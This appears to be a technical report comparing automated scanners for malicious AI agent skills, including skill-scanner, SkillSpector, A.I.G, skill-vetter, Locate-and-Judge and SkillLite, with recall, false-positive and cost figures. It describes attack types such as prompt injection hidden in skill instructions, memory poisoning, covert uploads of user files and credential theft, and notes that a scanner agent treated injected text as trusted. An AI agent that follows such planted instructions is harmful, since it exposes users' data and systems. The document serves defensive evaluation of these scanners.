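Several members of Liu's team had worked on the earlier scan, which also found vulnerabilities in 26.1% of skills. It relied on patterns in the files, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it couldn't distinguish malicious intent from developers' mistakes. The scan's 5.2% figure is about thirty times the share they later confirmed, although the two studies covered different collections of skills.

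Snyk's figures come from its ToxicSkills audit of February 2026. The headline refers to "1467 Malicious Payloads", but according to the announcement, these are skills with any security flaw, including passwords left in the text by mistake. Reviewers confirmed 76 skills as malicious. The accompanying *Technical Report* (2026) explains that the team had no time to review every flagged skill, so the true number may be higher. However, the 76 came from a historical copy of ClawHub, and the team counted a skill again whenever it reappeared under a new name or author. Only eight of the 76 were still online when Snyk published.

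Snyk also warns that a skill installed in the past month has a 13% chance of containing a critical flaw. That would be true only if people chose skills at random. Snyk's critical-level detectors flagged none of the popular skills in its sample.

The 90–100% recall that Snyk claims for those detectors appears to rest on the same audit's 76 confirmed skills. Reviewers had looked only at skills that Snyk's scanner flagged, so recall on this sample is bound to be high because it can't include attacks that the scanner missed completely.

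The three strictest estimates are between 0.16% and 0.31%, as is Koi's figure without the ClawHavoc skills. The three probably miss some malicious skills, because none of these teams had people review a random sample of the skills their filters passed. At a prevalence of 0.3%, reviewers would have to read about 1,000 randomly chosen skills to find three malicious ones, which explains why researchers filter first. For planning, 0.3% is a reasonable figure for an ordinary period, and 1% is more cautious. During a bulk upload like ClawHavoc, the share can exceed 10%.

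### Steps for building a reference set

An organization that wants to test a scanner on the skills its own staff install can build a smaller set in much the same way.

1. Write down the definition of malicious before collecting anything. Add an example for each category, and decide whether tools such as browse count.
2. Collect malicious skills from several marketplaces and campaigns, then add constructed attacks for the kinds that are missing. Keep the complete folder for each skill, since a scanner can't find an attack in a file that the dataset leaves out.
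3. Include harmless skills that are hard to judge, such as whoop-central, and not only popular, well-documented ones.
4. Record where each skill came from, its version and date, and the evidence for its label. Store the files so that nobody can run them by accident.
5. Have two people label each skill without seeing any scanner's verdict, and a third person settle disagreements. Keep risky and suspicious skills as separate groups and report how often the scanner flags them.
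6. Remove exact copies, group the near-copies and look for identical skills with opposite labels. Review those by hand or leave them out.
7. Set aside whole sources or campaigns for the final test, and don't use them to tune the scanner. Wang and colleagues' text classifiers wrongly flagged about 10% of harmless skills in a random split, but more than 60% when the skills came from sources missing from the training data.
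8. Check that the set is large enough. If a scanner catches 135 of 150 malicious skills, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 94%. Even with no false alarms on 300 harmless skills, the true false-positive rate could still be 1%, or about three false alarms for every malicious skill at a prevalence of 0.3%. Near-copies make the uncertainty larger, because they add little new information.
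9. After the test, reread the skills that the scanner got wrong, along with a random sample of those it got right. Correcting only the apparent errors would tilt the labels in the scanner's favour.

### Questions to ask about a published rate

- Does "malicious" mean intent to harm the user, harmful behaviour or any security flaw?
- Who or what assigned the labels, and did the scanner under test help to select the skills?
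- How many malicious skills remain without copies, and how many separate campaigns do they represent?
- Where did the harmless skills come from? Snyk took them from a different site than its malicious examples, which may make the two groups easier to tell apart.
- Which skills did the publisher leave out? Yang and colleagues excluded risky and suspicious skills, as well as scans that ended in an error. One scanner failed on 53 of 1,477 skills, and a marketplace would still have to decide what to do with those.
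- Which version of the scanner, language model and blocking threshold produced the rate?

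## How automated scanners read a skill

An automated scanner reads a skill's files, records findings, combines them into a score or verdict, and blocks the skill if the result crosses a threshold. It can miss an attack by failing to find the harmful part, or by finding it and rating it as minor or harmless. Yang and colleagues traced the misses of six scanners. When scanners that use fixed rules missed an attack, they had mostly failed to find the harmful part. Scanners with a language model had found it but let the skill through in 64% to 90% of their misses, depending on the scanner.

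Scanning methods range from a quick database lookup to an agent that spends several minutes exploring the folder. The CSV-summary skill, whose last step sends the user's file to an outside address "for validation", shows how they differ. Yang and colleagues used that skill only as an illustration and didn't scan it, so any prediction about how a scanner would handle it is inferred from how that scanner works.

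### Malware signatures and reputation

VirusTotal passes the files in a skill's package to about 70 antivirus engines and to services that rate web addresses. The engines look mainly for signatures, or patterns from known malware. According to Koc and colleagues, VirusTotal returns each engine's result and the proportion of engines that detected something. The marketplace then decides which results block a skill.

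If VirusTotal has already analyzed a file, a scanner can retrieve the results by looking up the file's hash. Cisco's *Skill Scanner* offers this lookup as an option for binary files, such as compiled programs, and uploads unknown files only if the user asks it to. A company with private skills may want to avoid uploading, because that sends files to an outside service.

VirusTotal would flag the upload in the CSV skill only if the outside address already had a bad reputation. Its language-model summary might mention the upload, but that is a different and more expensive kind of check.

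### Fixed rules and data-flow analysis

A fixed rule describes a suspicious pattern, such as a command that downloads a program and runs it immediately, and assigns it a severity. ClawHub's scanner applies static rules of this kind to every readable file and turns the matches into a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. This takes about 0.05 seconds per skill.

Cisco's skill-scanner adds data-flow analysis, which traces where a value goes. For example, a Python script might read a password and, forty lines later, send a variable to a website. Neither line is much evidence on its own, but data-flow analysis can establish that the variable holds the password. The scanner does this for Python and shell code, and also looks for suspicious combinations of behaviour across files. It blocks a skill if any finding is high or critical severity, and otherwise reports the skill as safe.

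NVIDIA's SkillSpector concentrates on threats specific to agents, such as memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information in the agent's memory. NVIDIA's *scanning agent skills* lists 64 patterns in 16 categories, plus a check of the skill's software dependencies against OSV.dev, a database of known vulnerabilities. SkillSpector adds up the severity of its findings, increases the total if the skill contains executable scripts, and recommends against installation if the total exceeds a set threshold. Several moderate findings can therefore add up to a block, whereas in skill-scanner no number of medium findings is enough.

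The open-source scanner skillscan-security, which no marketplace uses, gives each finding a severity and a confidence score. Under the strict policy in Yang and colleagues' tests, only findings with a confidence of at least 0.75 count. The scanner blocks a skill if the total score reaches 70, or if a finding matches a rule that blocks regardless of the total. It also has rules for combinations of actions, such as reading a secret and then contacting the network.

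Rules are fast and give the same result every time, but they detect only what someone has anticipated. SkillSpector's rules caught the SSH key that Evilweather adds, while another scanner had no rule for that behaviour. Rules also match harmless text that resembles what they are meant to detect. For example, skillscan-security flagged an ordinary JavaScript function declaration as code that runs dynamically generated commands.

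Data-flow analysis cannot trace the upload in the CSV skill because it is written as a sentence rather than as code. A rule might still match the outside address. In a similar case in the tests, skillscan-security reported a skill's upload of customer data as undeclared network access but gave it only medium severity, so the skill passed. Raising the severity would make many harmless skills fail, because the same rule matches 29% of them, compared with 48% of the malicious ones.

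The CSV skill would therefore probably pass a rules-only scan. In one test set where the attacks are written in ordinary language, skill-scanner's rules caught 7.5% of the malicious skills and SkillSpector's caught 11.8%.

### A single prompt to a language model

skill-scanner can also send the skill to a language model. It joins as much of the skill's contents as its limits allow into one prompt and asks for a list of security findings, each with a category, a severity and an explanation. It then merges this list with the findings from its rules. If both report the same problem, it keeps the higher severity. The blocking rule stays the same, so one high or critical finding from either source is enough.

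The model can recognize the upload in the CSV skill as suspicious because it reads that step together with the skill's stated purpose, and a tool that summarizes a local file has no obvious need to send it anywhere. On the same set of ordinary-language attacks, adding the model Qwen3.6 raised skill-scanner's detection rate from 7.5% to 96.8%. That doesn't guarantee that the scanner will flag the CSV skill, because the model must also rate the upload as high or critical.

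Yang and colleagues recorded 200 misses by this version of skill-scanner across three models. In 119 of them, the scanner found the harmful behaviour but rated it too low to block. In another 66 it reported nothing, and in 39 of those cases the model had never received the skill's instructions. A model can also miss an attack that is in the text it receives. One skill told users to copy and run a script from an outside site before they could summarize YouTube videos, and DeepSeek-V4 treated this as a normal installation step.

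### Adding findings or discarding them

The most important design choice is whether the model can only add findings or can also discard them. In the setup that Yang and colleagues tested, skill-scanner's model can only add findings or raise their severity. SkillSpector's model can both add and discard findings.

SkillSpector first uses three language-model analyzers to inspect each file for particular problems, such as prompt injection or a mismatch between what the skill declares and what it does. A second pass checks all the findings, including those from the fixed rules, against the file's contents and keeps only those the model confirms with a confidence of at least 0.6. SkillSpector calculates its score from the remaining findings.

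| | Rules only | With Qwen3.6 | With DeepSeek-V4 | With GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner, false-positive rate | 12.0% | 17.8% | 17.6% | 16.6% |
| skill-scanner, recall | 36.1% | 95.1% | 94.1% | 88.1% |
| SkillSpector, false-positive rate | 17.3% | 7.0% | 10.3% | 22.2% |
| SkillSpector, recall | 52.0% | 68.7% | 85.8% | 94.2% |

When the model can only add findings, every skill that the rules block stays blocked, so recall and the false-positive rate can rise but never fall. With Qwen3.6, skill-scanner caught 523 more malicious skills and blocked 34 more harmless ones, which is a good tradeoff. But even a perfect model couldn't have released the 71 harmless skills that the rules had already blocked.

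This design also keeps every mistake a weak model makes. In *SKILLLITE*, Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran skill-scanner with Gemma4:e4b, a model small enough to run on a single graphics card. The scanner's false-positive rate on MalSkillBench rose to 46%, from 12% with rules alone.

A model that is allowed to discard findings can correct the rules' mistakes, but it can also clear a real attack. Yang and colleagues found that in 109 of SkillSpector's misses, the rules alone would have blocked the skill but the model's review let it through, mostly when the model was Qwen3.6. Letting a model discard findings does not guarantee fewer false alarms either, since GPT-5.4 added more than it removed.

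Letting a model discard findings is probably worth the risk for a marketplace that blocks skills automatically, provided the operator has tested that particular model. If another reviewer will examine the findings anyway, it makes more sense to keep them all. Cisco's skill-scanner has an optional "meta-analyzer" that filters out suspected false positives, which Yang and colleagues didn't turn on.

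SkillSpector's result for the CSV skill is hard to predict. The analyzer that looks for mismatches would probably flag a summarizing tool that uploads files, but the second pass might classify "validation" as a legitimate reason. Even if the finding remained, it might not reach the threshold alone, because a skill without scripts doesn't get the higher multiplier.

### Agents that explore the files

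Instead of putting the skill into a prompt, a scanner can give a language-model agent tools to open and search the files. Tencent's A.I.G, which ClawHub uses, does this in three stages:

1. The agent explores the files to learn what the skill is for and how its parts fit together.
2. It compares the behaviour described in SKILL.md with the implementation and records malicious behaviour or exploitable weaknesses, with evidence.
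3. It reviews its own findings, removes those it considers false alarms or not feasible, and merges duplicates.

A.I.G starts with a score of 100 and subtracts points for each remaining finding according to its severity. It gives no final verdict, so Yang and colleagues counted a score of 60 or lower as a block. One high-severity finding or two medium-severity ones are enough to lower the score that far.

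skill-vetter is itself a skill. Its instructions lead a coding agent through checking the skill's source, reading every file for warning signs, judging whether the requested permissions fit the stated purpose, and classifying the risk. It has no points system. The agent writes a report that ends in a verdict, and the researchers counted "do not install" as a block. They ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and allowed the agent to read and search files but not to run code or use the web. Other users should restrict it in the same way, because the agent reads text that an attacker may have written to influence it.

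Both agents would probably detect the upload in the CSV skill but could still judge it harmless. SKILL.md openly describes the upload, so A.I.G would find no mismatch between the description and the implementation. In one test, it dismissed a prompt injection because it treated SKILL.md as trusted instructions. skill-vetter more usefully checks whether summarizing a file requires network access. However, in 92 of its 177 misses, it detected malicious instructions but dismissed them because the skill, like the CSV skill, contained no executable code.

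skill-vetter dismissed other findings because it saw no direct harm or considered them a matter of quality. In 19 cases, it advised the user to fix the problem before installing the skill but didn't advise against installation. A.I.G dismissed a relevant finding in 324 of its 412 misses, most often because it considered the problem outside its scope. These counts combine three models, so one skill can appear up to three times.

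Better instructions can correct some of this. Yang and colleagues added two passages to skill-vetter's prompt. In the first, they told the agent not to dismiss an identified attack for reasons such as the absence of code. In the second, they explained that ordinary behaviour, such as logging in to the service a skill is built for, is not an attack. On 300 new skills from MalSkillBench, half of them malicious, GPT-5.4's false alarms fell from an average of 66 to 9 and its misses from 11 to 6. But with Qwen3.6 on a different benchmark, misses rose from 109 to 114 out of 154.

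### What each scan costs

Yang and colleagues measured the time per skill and estimated the cost at commercial prices. The ranges cover three language models. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Scanner | Tokens per skill | Time per skill | Model cost per skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's static rules | None | 0.05 seconds | None |
| SkillSpector, rules only | None | 1 second | None |
| skill-scanner, rules only | None | 4 seconds | None |
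| skillscan-security | None | 25 seconds | None |
| skill-scanner with a model | 8,000–11,000 | 22–69 seconds | $0.0004–$0.03 |
| SkillSpector with a model | 49,000–73,000 | 21–160 seconds | $0.003–$0.16 |
| skill-vetter | 95,000–176,000 | 70–137 seconds | $0.001–$0.51 |
| A.I.G | 170,000–306,000 | 110–271 seconds | $0.005–$0.55 |

Cost depends more on the model than on the scanner. Running A.I.G once on the 67,453 ClawHub skills in the May snapshot would cost about $310 with Qwen3.6 and $37,000 with GPT-5.4. Spending more didn't reliably improve the results. For example, skill-vetter performed best overall with Qwen3.6, its cheapest model.

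### Locate-and-Judge

Locate-and-Judge, the scanner presented in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, saves money by sending only a few passages to an expensive model. It relies on attention, the weights that determine how strongly a language model draws on each earlier token as it processes a text. The researchers reason that a malicious instruction can work only if the agent's model attends to it.

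The scanner first divides the skill into passages such as paragraphs, list items and blocks of code. A very small model, with half a billion parameters, then reads the whole skill. Its prompt asks it to understand the instructions and tells it not to judge whether they are malicious. The scanner ignores the model's answer and uses only its attention weights. For each token *i* in the skill, it calculates

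*A*(*i*) = the average of *a*(*l*, *h*, *q*, *i*) over all *l*, *h* and *q*,

where *a* is the attention that token *q* at the end of the prompt pays to token *i*, in layer *l* and attention head *h* of the model. (A head is one of several parallel attention calculations in a layer.) The average covers the last four layers and all their heads. A passage's score is the sum of *A*(*i*) over its tokens.

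The scanner sends the five highest-scoring passages, with a little of the surrounding text, to a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which estimates the probability that each passage contains a malicious instruction. The scanner flags the skill if the highest estimate exceeds a threshold. The researchers set this threshold so that the scanner flagged no harmless skills in their calibration data.

Locate-and-Judge was first tested on 141 skills, 21 of which contained an inserted attack. It caught 11 of the 21 and raised no false alarms. The same judge caught 10 when it examined every passage, so the test is too small to show that selecting passages first improves detection. Ranking passages by attention put the malicious one in the top five for 18 of the 21 skills, so most of the misses happened at the judging step. Ranking them by suspicious keywords also put it in the top five for 18 skills.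 Attention did better only when ten passages were selected, including the malicious one for 20 skills compared with 18 for keywords.

The researchers then scanned 134,934 skills from LobeHub, skills.sh and ClawHub. The judge read an average of 660 tokens per skill, compared with 1,878 when it read each skill in full, and the estimated cost fell from $76 to $34. The saving is useful but much smaller than the "order-of-magnitude" reduction in the paper's abstract.

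Two of the researchers reviewed 359 skills that Locate-and-Judge or the full reading had flagged. They confirmed 131 as malicious, classified 80 as tools for security testing or attacks on others, and found 27 false alarms. They couldn't agree on the other 121. The reported precision of 83% is 131 divided by 158, which excludes the disputed skills and the security tools. Only 36% of all 359 flagged skills were confirmed as malicious.

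Of the 131, Locate-and-Judge flagged 109 and the full reading flagged 81. The difference came from skills that hid an attack behind a harmless cover story, where Locate-and-Judge found 68 of 82 and the full reading found 37. The researchers think pages of ordinary documentation distract a judge that has to read everything. But Locate-and-Judge also raised 23 of the 27 false alarms, against 7 for the full reading, often on skills containing malware warnings or fake passwords for testing. The full reading was better at finding some short installation commands, so the researchers suggest using it as a second pass. None of these figures measures recall across the marketplaces, because nobody reviewed the skills that both methods passed.

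The CSV skill is short and its upload is a separate step, so that step would have a good chance of reaching the judge. But the judge would receive little of the surrounding skill and might lack the context to determine whether the validation service was legitimate.

### SkillLite

Ou and colleagues designed SkillLite for organizations that don't want to send private skills to a commercial model and can't run a large one themselves. Small models are poor at finding a few suspicious details in a large folder and judging them at the same time. SkillLite therefore divides the work:

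1. Fixed rules extract evidence from all the files, such as network connections, access to passwords and attempts to avoid asking the user for approval. Each finding includes the file and the text that triggered it.
2. The small model reads SKILL.md and lists the skill's purpose and the capabilities it should need. A deployment tool might need network access, for example, while a document formatter might not.
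3. The program adds the surrounding text to each finding and combines everything in an evidence report.
4. The model reads the report and decides whether each behaviour is necessary, whether there is evidence of a harmless explanation, and whether several steps together amount to an attack.

The model makes the final judgement of malicious or benign and gives a confidence score. The rules supply evidence but can't block a skill themselves. For the most serious risks, such as bypassing the user's approval, the prompt includes an instruction not to accept a general claim that the behaviour is useful.

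The results below are for Gemma4:e4b on one graphics card. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* into a score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), with a maximum of 1.

| Test set | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 | Time per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalSkillBench | 86.9% | 5.1% | 0.905 | 27 seconds |
| SkillTrustBench | 96.1% | 5.0% | 0.966 | 29 seconds |
| Liu and colleagues' marketplace skills | 73.7% | 4.8% | 0.807 | 19 seconds |

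The marketplace result is the most relevant to real use, but it relies on Liu and colleagues' disputed labels. Even so, dividing the work clearly helps. When Gemma4:e4b simply read the same skills and gave a verdict, it caught 3.8% of those labelled malicious. On SkillTrustBench, SkillLite's recall fell from 96% to 33% without the evidence extraction, and to 29% without the analysis of the skill's purpose.

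SkillLite's main advantages over A.I.G are its speed and lower rate of false alarms. With the same small model, A.I.G caught more of the malicious marketplace skills (87%) but took 94 seconds per skill and flagged 17% of the harmless ones. Ou and colleagues don't give a price for SkillLite, which would depend on the hardware. SkillLite's performance also depends on the model, and with Mixtral it caught only 31% of the malicious skills in MalSkillBench.

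SkillLite works less well on skills without code. Its F1 on the marketplace skills was 0.93 for those with one programming language and 0.46 for those with none. The result for the CSV skill depends largely on whether the extraction rules flag the upload as network activity. If they do, the model can compare the upload with the capabilities a summarizing tool needs and will probably classify it as unnecessary. If they don't, the small model still receives the text of SKILL.md but has to detect the problem without that flag.

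## How often automated scanners are right

In the broadest independent test of skill scanners, by Yang and colleagues, skill-vetter performed best when it used the model Qwen3.6. It caught 93.0% of the malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. Other researchers have measured much lower detection rates or many more false alarms, sometimes for the same scanner. The results differ mostly because the studies tested different skills and because some scanners ran with a language model and others without one.

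### Six scanners on the same skills

In a November 2026 study, Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. The skills came from seven datasets, two drawn from real marketplaces and five containing attacks that researchers had constructed. Marketplaces use four of the scanners. The team included the other two, skillscan-security and skill-vetter, which had done well in earlier benchmarks, to see whether marketplaces were overlooking something better.

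The team ran each scanner that uses a language model once with each of three models. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash have published weights, so the team ran them on its own hardware. The third model, GPT-5.4, is a commercial model from OpenAI. The costs below are for 1,000 skills at commercial prices.

| Scanner | Model | Recall | False-positive rate | Model cost per 1,000 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
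| ClawHub's static rules | None | 7.4% | 0% | None |
| skillscan-security | None | 85.1% | 50.4% | None |
| skill-scanner | None | 36.1% | 12.0% | None |
| skill-scanner | Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% | $0.40 |
| skill-scanner | DeepSeek-V4 | 94.1% | 17.6% | $1.27 |
| skill-scanner | GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 16.6% | $31 |
| SkillSpector | None | 52.0% | 17.3% | None |
| SkillSpector | Qwen3.6 | 68.7% | 7.0% | $3.16 |
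| SkillSpector | DeepSeek-V4 | 85.8% | 10.3% | $9.96 |
| SkillSpector | GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% | $162 |
| skill-vetter | Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% | $1.16 |
| skill-vetter | DeepSeek-V4 | 92.4% | 7.1% | $7.23 |
| skill-vetter | GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 30.8% | $506 |
| A.I.G | Qwen3.6 | 87.5% | 13.6% | $4.66 |
| A.I.G | DeepSeek-V4 | 79.8% | 7.3% | $16.60 |
| A.I.G | GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% | $553 |

skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 had the highest recall, but it flagged nearly three times as many harmless skills as skill-vetter did with the same model. Changing the model can matter as much as changing the scanner. When skill-vetter ran on GPT-5.4 instead of Qwen3.6, it caught 1.6 percentage points more of the malicious skills, flagged almost five times as many harmless ones and cost more than 400 times as much.

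Even the best of these results would create a lot of work for reviewers. Malicious skills made up 60% of the test, so about 96% of the skills that skill-vetter flagged with Qwen3.6 were malicious. If 0.3% of skills were malicious, the same error rates would give a precision of about 4%, or one malicious skill in every 23 flagged.

ClawHub's static rules raised no false alarms on 591 harmless skills, but their true false-positive rate could still be about 0.5%. If 0.3% of skills are malicious, that rate would reduce their precision to about 4%, so the rules may be less safe for automatic blocking than they look. They caught only 66 malicious skills, 61 of them from Guo and colleagues' marketplace collection, where most skills used the fake prerequisites known from ClawHavoc. The rules probably detect that kind of attack and little else.

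Few of the attacks in the test were designed to evade these scanners, and other researchers have shown that attackers who adapt can evade them.

### Results on real marketplace skills

The totals don't show how uneven the results were on the two marketplace datasets. Liu and colleagues' collection contributed 95 malicious skills, and Guo and colleagues' contributed 148.

| Scanner and model | Recall, Liu and colleagues' skills | Recall, Guo and colleagues' skills |
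|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter, Qwen3.6 | 87.4% | 94.6% |
| skill-vetter, GPT-5.4 | 66.3% | 100% |
| skill-scanner, Qwen3.6 | 91.6% | 100% |
| skill-scanner, GPT-5.4 | 38.9% | 98.6% |
| A.I.G, DeepSeek-V4 | 9.5% | 79.1% |
| SkillSpector, rules only | 95.8% | 41.2% |
| ClawHub's static rules | 0% | 41.2% |

A.I.G with DeepSeek-V4 caught about 80% of malicious skills overall but only 9 of the 95 in Liu and colleagues' collection. SkillSpector's rules were mediocre overall but did better on that collection than most of the scanners that use a language model. A single actor produced more than half of the skills that Liu and colleagues originally labelled malicious, which may explain these results, because a scanner that misjudges this actor's template misses dozens of skills at once.

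The 34 harmless skills in that collection were also hard to classify, since all of them had originally been labeled malicious. Skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 flagged about eight of them, or 24%, a figure calculated from the published scores. The sample is small and deliberately hard, but a marketplace will also have harmless skills that look suspicious.

Verdicts on individual skills can change from one scan to the next, because language models partly choose their words at random. Yang and colleagues ran the scanners three times with Qwen3.6. On Liu and colleagues' skills, A.I.G changed its verdict at least once for 64% of the skills, SkillSpector for 57%, skill-vetter for 33% and skill-scanner for 16%. The overall scores were mostly stable, since new errors replaced old ones. A clean result from rescanning an unchanged skill therefore doesn't disprove an earlier flag.

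### Why scanners flag harmless skills

To explain the false alarms, the team classified 2,790 findings behind them, taking at most three from each wrongly flagged skill. The largest group, 36%, concerned access to credentials or to files and settings on the user's machine. One example involved clawcall, a skill that makes phone calls for the user, such as to book a table. It sends its API key to the ClawCall service, which issued the key. Programs normally log in this way, but a scanner treated it as theft and blocked the skill.

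Another 19% concerned code that an attacker might be able to exploit, such as a script that runs shell commands. In more than half of these cases, the commands used only local inputs, such as the user's own files. A further 12% were supposed mismatches between what a skill declared and what it did. Some were real, but an incomplete description is usually a sign of poor documentation.

The remaining causes include ordinary software installation. SkillSpector flagged the official installation command for SDKMAN, a tool for managing programming software, because someone could compromise the download site, a risk with almost any download. When run with GPT-5.4, SkillSpector also flagged a trading skill called vibetrader for lacking risk warnings and a confirmation step before live trades. Those are reasonable complaints about the design, but they don't make vibetrader malicious.

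### Why scanners miss malicious skills

Scanners without a language model missed malicious skills 1,935 times in total. In 83% of these cases, they had no rule that matched the attack.

The four scanners with a language model missed malicious skills 1,243 times across the three models. These misses divide as follows:

- In 47%, the scanner had a relevant finding and then discarded it.
- In 28%, it reported the harmful behaviour but rated it too low to block the skill.
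- In 21%, it didn't find the harmful part.
- In 4%, the skill was mislabelled and contained no identifiable attack.

The customer-data upload that skillscan-security rated as medium severity is an example of too low a rating, although that scanner uses only rules.

Errors are harder to fix by adjusting a threshold when a scanner finds a problem and then dismisses it. One skill's set-up script changed where the computer would download software packages from in future. skill-vetter identified that this could lead to tampered packages, but let the skill through on the grounds that changing a setting did no direct harm. A.I.G found that a skill called financial-analysis contained instructions to bias company valuations, but dismissed them as a compliance issue.

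An operator can catch some of these misses by keeping the scanner's intermediate findings as well as its verdict. A reviewer who sees "changes the package source" next to a clean verdict can question the scanner's reasoning. This gives reviewers more to read, because the scanner also discards findings about harmless skills.

### What the revised prompts gained

Yang and colleagues added the two passages to skill-vetter's prompt in response to these errors. They then tested the new version three times on skills they hadn't used before. MalSkillBench and SkillTrustBench each supplied 150 malicious and 150 harmless skills. SkillSafetyBench, which they hadn't used in the error analysis, supplied 154 malicious and 112 harmless skills. The table gives the average number of errors per run.

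| Test set | Model | Misses, original → revised | False alarms, original → revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalSkillBench | Qwen3.6 | 22.7 → 19.7 | 12.7 → 7.7 |
| MalSkillBench | DeepSeek-V4 | 20.3 → 14.3 | 19.3 → 5.0 |
| MalSkillBench | GPT-5.4 | 10.7 → 6.3 | 66.3 → 8.7 |
| SkillTrustBench | Qwen3.6 | 8.7 → 7.3 | 5.7 → 2.7 |
| SkillTrustBench | DeepSeek-V4 | 5.7 → 6.3 | 5.7 → 2.3 |
| SkillTrustBench | GPT-5.4 | 1.3 → 2.0 | 53.0 → 15.0 |
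| SkillSafetyBench | Qwen3.6 | 109.3 → 114.3 | 1.7 → 0.7 |
| SkillSafetyBench | DeepSeek-V4 | 103.0 → 65.3 | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| SkillSafetyBench | GPT-5.4 | 52.3 → 32.3 | 7.7 → 1.7 |

The F1 score improved in eight of the nine combinations. The largest improvement was a drop in false alarms with GPT-5.4, which suggests that the model's earlier over-flagging came mainly from how it interpreted the task. The change is easy for anyone already running skill-vetter, because it requires only a few paragraphs of text.

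The headline figure may not carry over to other malicious skills, however. Qwen3.6 with the original prompt caught 93.0% of malicious skills in the main test but only about 29% of those in SkillSafetyBench. The revised prompt didn't help Qwen3.6. GPT-5.4 did much better with the revised prompt but still missed about one in five.

### Skills from unfamiliar sources

Wang and colleagues tested this problem with MaliciousSkillBench, their merged dataset, by training simple text classifiers to learn which words tend to appear in malicious and harmless skills. The strongest classifier gave more weight to words that are common in one skill but rare in the rest. It wrongly flagged 9.4% of the harmless skills when the training and test skills came from the same sources.

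The next test used skills from three sources that had been left out of the training data entirely. The classifier still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills, but it also flagged 340 of the 545 harmless ones, or 62.4%. One source accounted for 293 of these false positives. The classifier had apparently learned the writing style of its training sources and treated an unfamiliar style as a sign of malice. Balancing the training data reduced the false-positive rate to 43.3%, still far too high for a marketplace.

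Wang and colleagues ran three existing scanners, all without a language model, on the same test. SkillFortify, which the other studies don't cover, checks for dangerous patterns and undeclared capabilities.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained text classifier | 95.6% | 62.4% |
| SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillSpector | 0% | 0.6% |

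SkillFortify flagged harmless skills about twice as often as malicious ones, so on these skills a flag was evidence that a skill was harmless. The other two scanners raised few false alarms because they flagged almost nothing.

These results look incompatible with the 95.1% recall that Yang and colleagues report for skill-scanner. The main reason for the gap is that Wang and colleagues left out the language model. But there must be other reasons, because even without a language model, skill-scanner caught 36.1% in Yang and colleagues' test and SkillSpector caught 52.0%.

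One difference between the studies is that Wang and colleagues gave the scanners only each skill's main text. A rule that looks for a password-stealing script can't match if the scanner never receives the script. The studies also differ in the kinds of attack they tested. Most of the malicious skills in Wang and colleagues' three sources came from SkillHarm, a dataset of attacks inserted into other skills. Yang and colleagues' test included a similar dataset, Skill-Inject. On its 100 malicious skills, skill-scanner's rules caught none and SkillSpector's caught 15. The two studies therefore agree fairly well on how well rules detect inserted attacks.

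Keeping the sources out of the training data matters for the classifier, but it can't have hurt the scanners directly because Wang and colleagues didn't train them. For the scanners, it only determined which skills they were tested on.

A third study of Cisco's scanner, *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), reports a recall of 91% and a false-positive rate of 55% without a language model. With the small model Qwen3:8B, recall was 85% and the scanner flagged 40 of 60 harmless skills. Chance alone can't explain the difference from Wang and colleagues' 1.1%, even with a sample this small. Across the three studies, the recall of skill-scanner's rules ranges from 2.5% to 91%. None of these figures is a reliable guide for a buyer who hasn't tested the scanner on skills like those their own staff install.

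### Results with newer models

Yang and colleagues' comparison doesn't include any developer's newest model. *SkillScreen* (October 2026) tested the more recent GPT-5.5, which caught 72.1% of malicious skills. It caught 87.9% when given eight labelled examples, and 71.1% with a higher reasoning setting.

That result is relevant to ClawHub, whose judge has also run on GPT-5.5. ClawHub's judge may do better because it also receives scanner results and the publisher's history. But the model on its own had a miss rate of more than a quarter, which is a good reason to publish ClawHub's error rates.

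SkillScreen is a screening model that its developers tuned to miss as few malicious skills as possible. It caught 98.7% to 99.1% of them and flagged 20% to 24% of the harmless ones. At the same recall, GPT-5.5 with the eight examples flagged 28% of the harmless skills. SkillScreen also detected 346 of the 419 malicious skills that GPT-5.5 had missed. A screen like this could reduce the number of skills that a slower check has to examine, but it would flag far too many harmless skills to be used for automatic blocking.

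A newer model won't necessarily improve an existing scanner. In Yang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 gave the best F1 score for only two of the four scanners. An operator who changes the model should measure the false positive and false negative rates again.

### Where static analysis stops working

Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsMetric*, tried to find out which attacks static analysis can detect at all. Their scanner uses no language model and gives each skill five scores. These measure dangerous patterns (*s*₁), statistical oddities such as encoded data (*s*₂), suspicious data flows (*s*₃), unusual combinations of software packages (*s*₄), and differences between declared and actual capabilities (*s*₅). The total is

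*S* = 0.15*s*₁ + 0.20*s*₂ + 0.30*s*₃ + 0.15*s*₄ + 0.10*s*₅ + bonus.

The scanner adds a bonus of 5 points when two independent checks detect something and 10 when three or more do. It flags a skill at 25 points out of 100. Data flow has the greatest weight because harmless code rarely reads a secret, transforms it and sends it out.

The team tested this on 2,000 ordinary skills and 266 malicious ones that they had made themselves, covering 16 types of attack. The scanner caught 62% of the malicious skills and, by calculation from the published precision, flagged about 5% of the others. Results by type were very different:

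| Type of attack | Malicious skills | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft | 28 | 93% |
| Persistent backdoor | 11 | 64% |
| Prompt injection | 12 | 42% |
| Running a script from a remote site | 29 | 28% |
| Destroying the user's files | 11 | 0% |

A script that deletes a user's projects can contain the same commands as one that clears out temporary files. Telling them apart requires knowing what the files are and whether the user wants them deleted. The prompt injections that the scanner caught all included code. Some types had only 11 or 12 examples, so the individual percentages are rough. But the gap between the percentages for data theft and file destruction is too large to be due to sampling.

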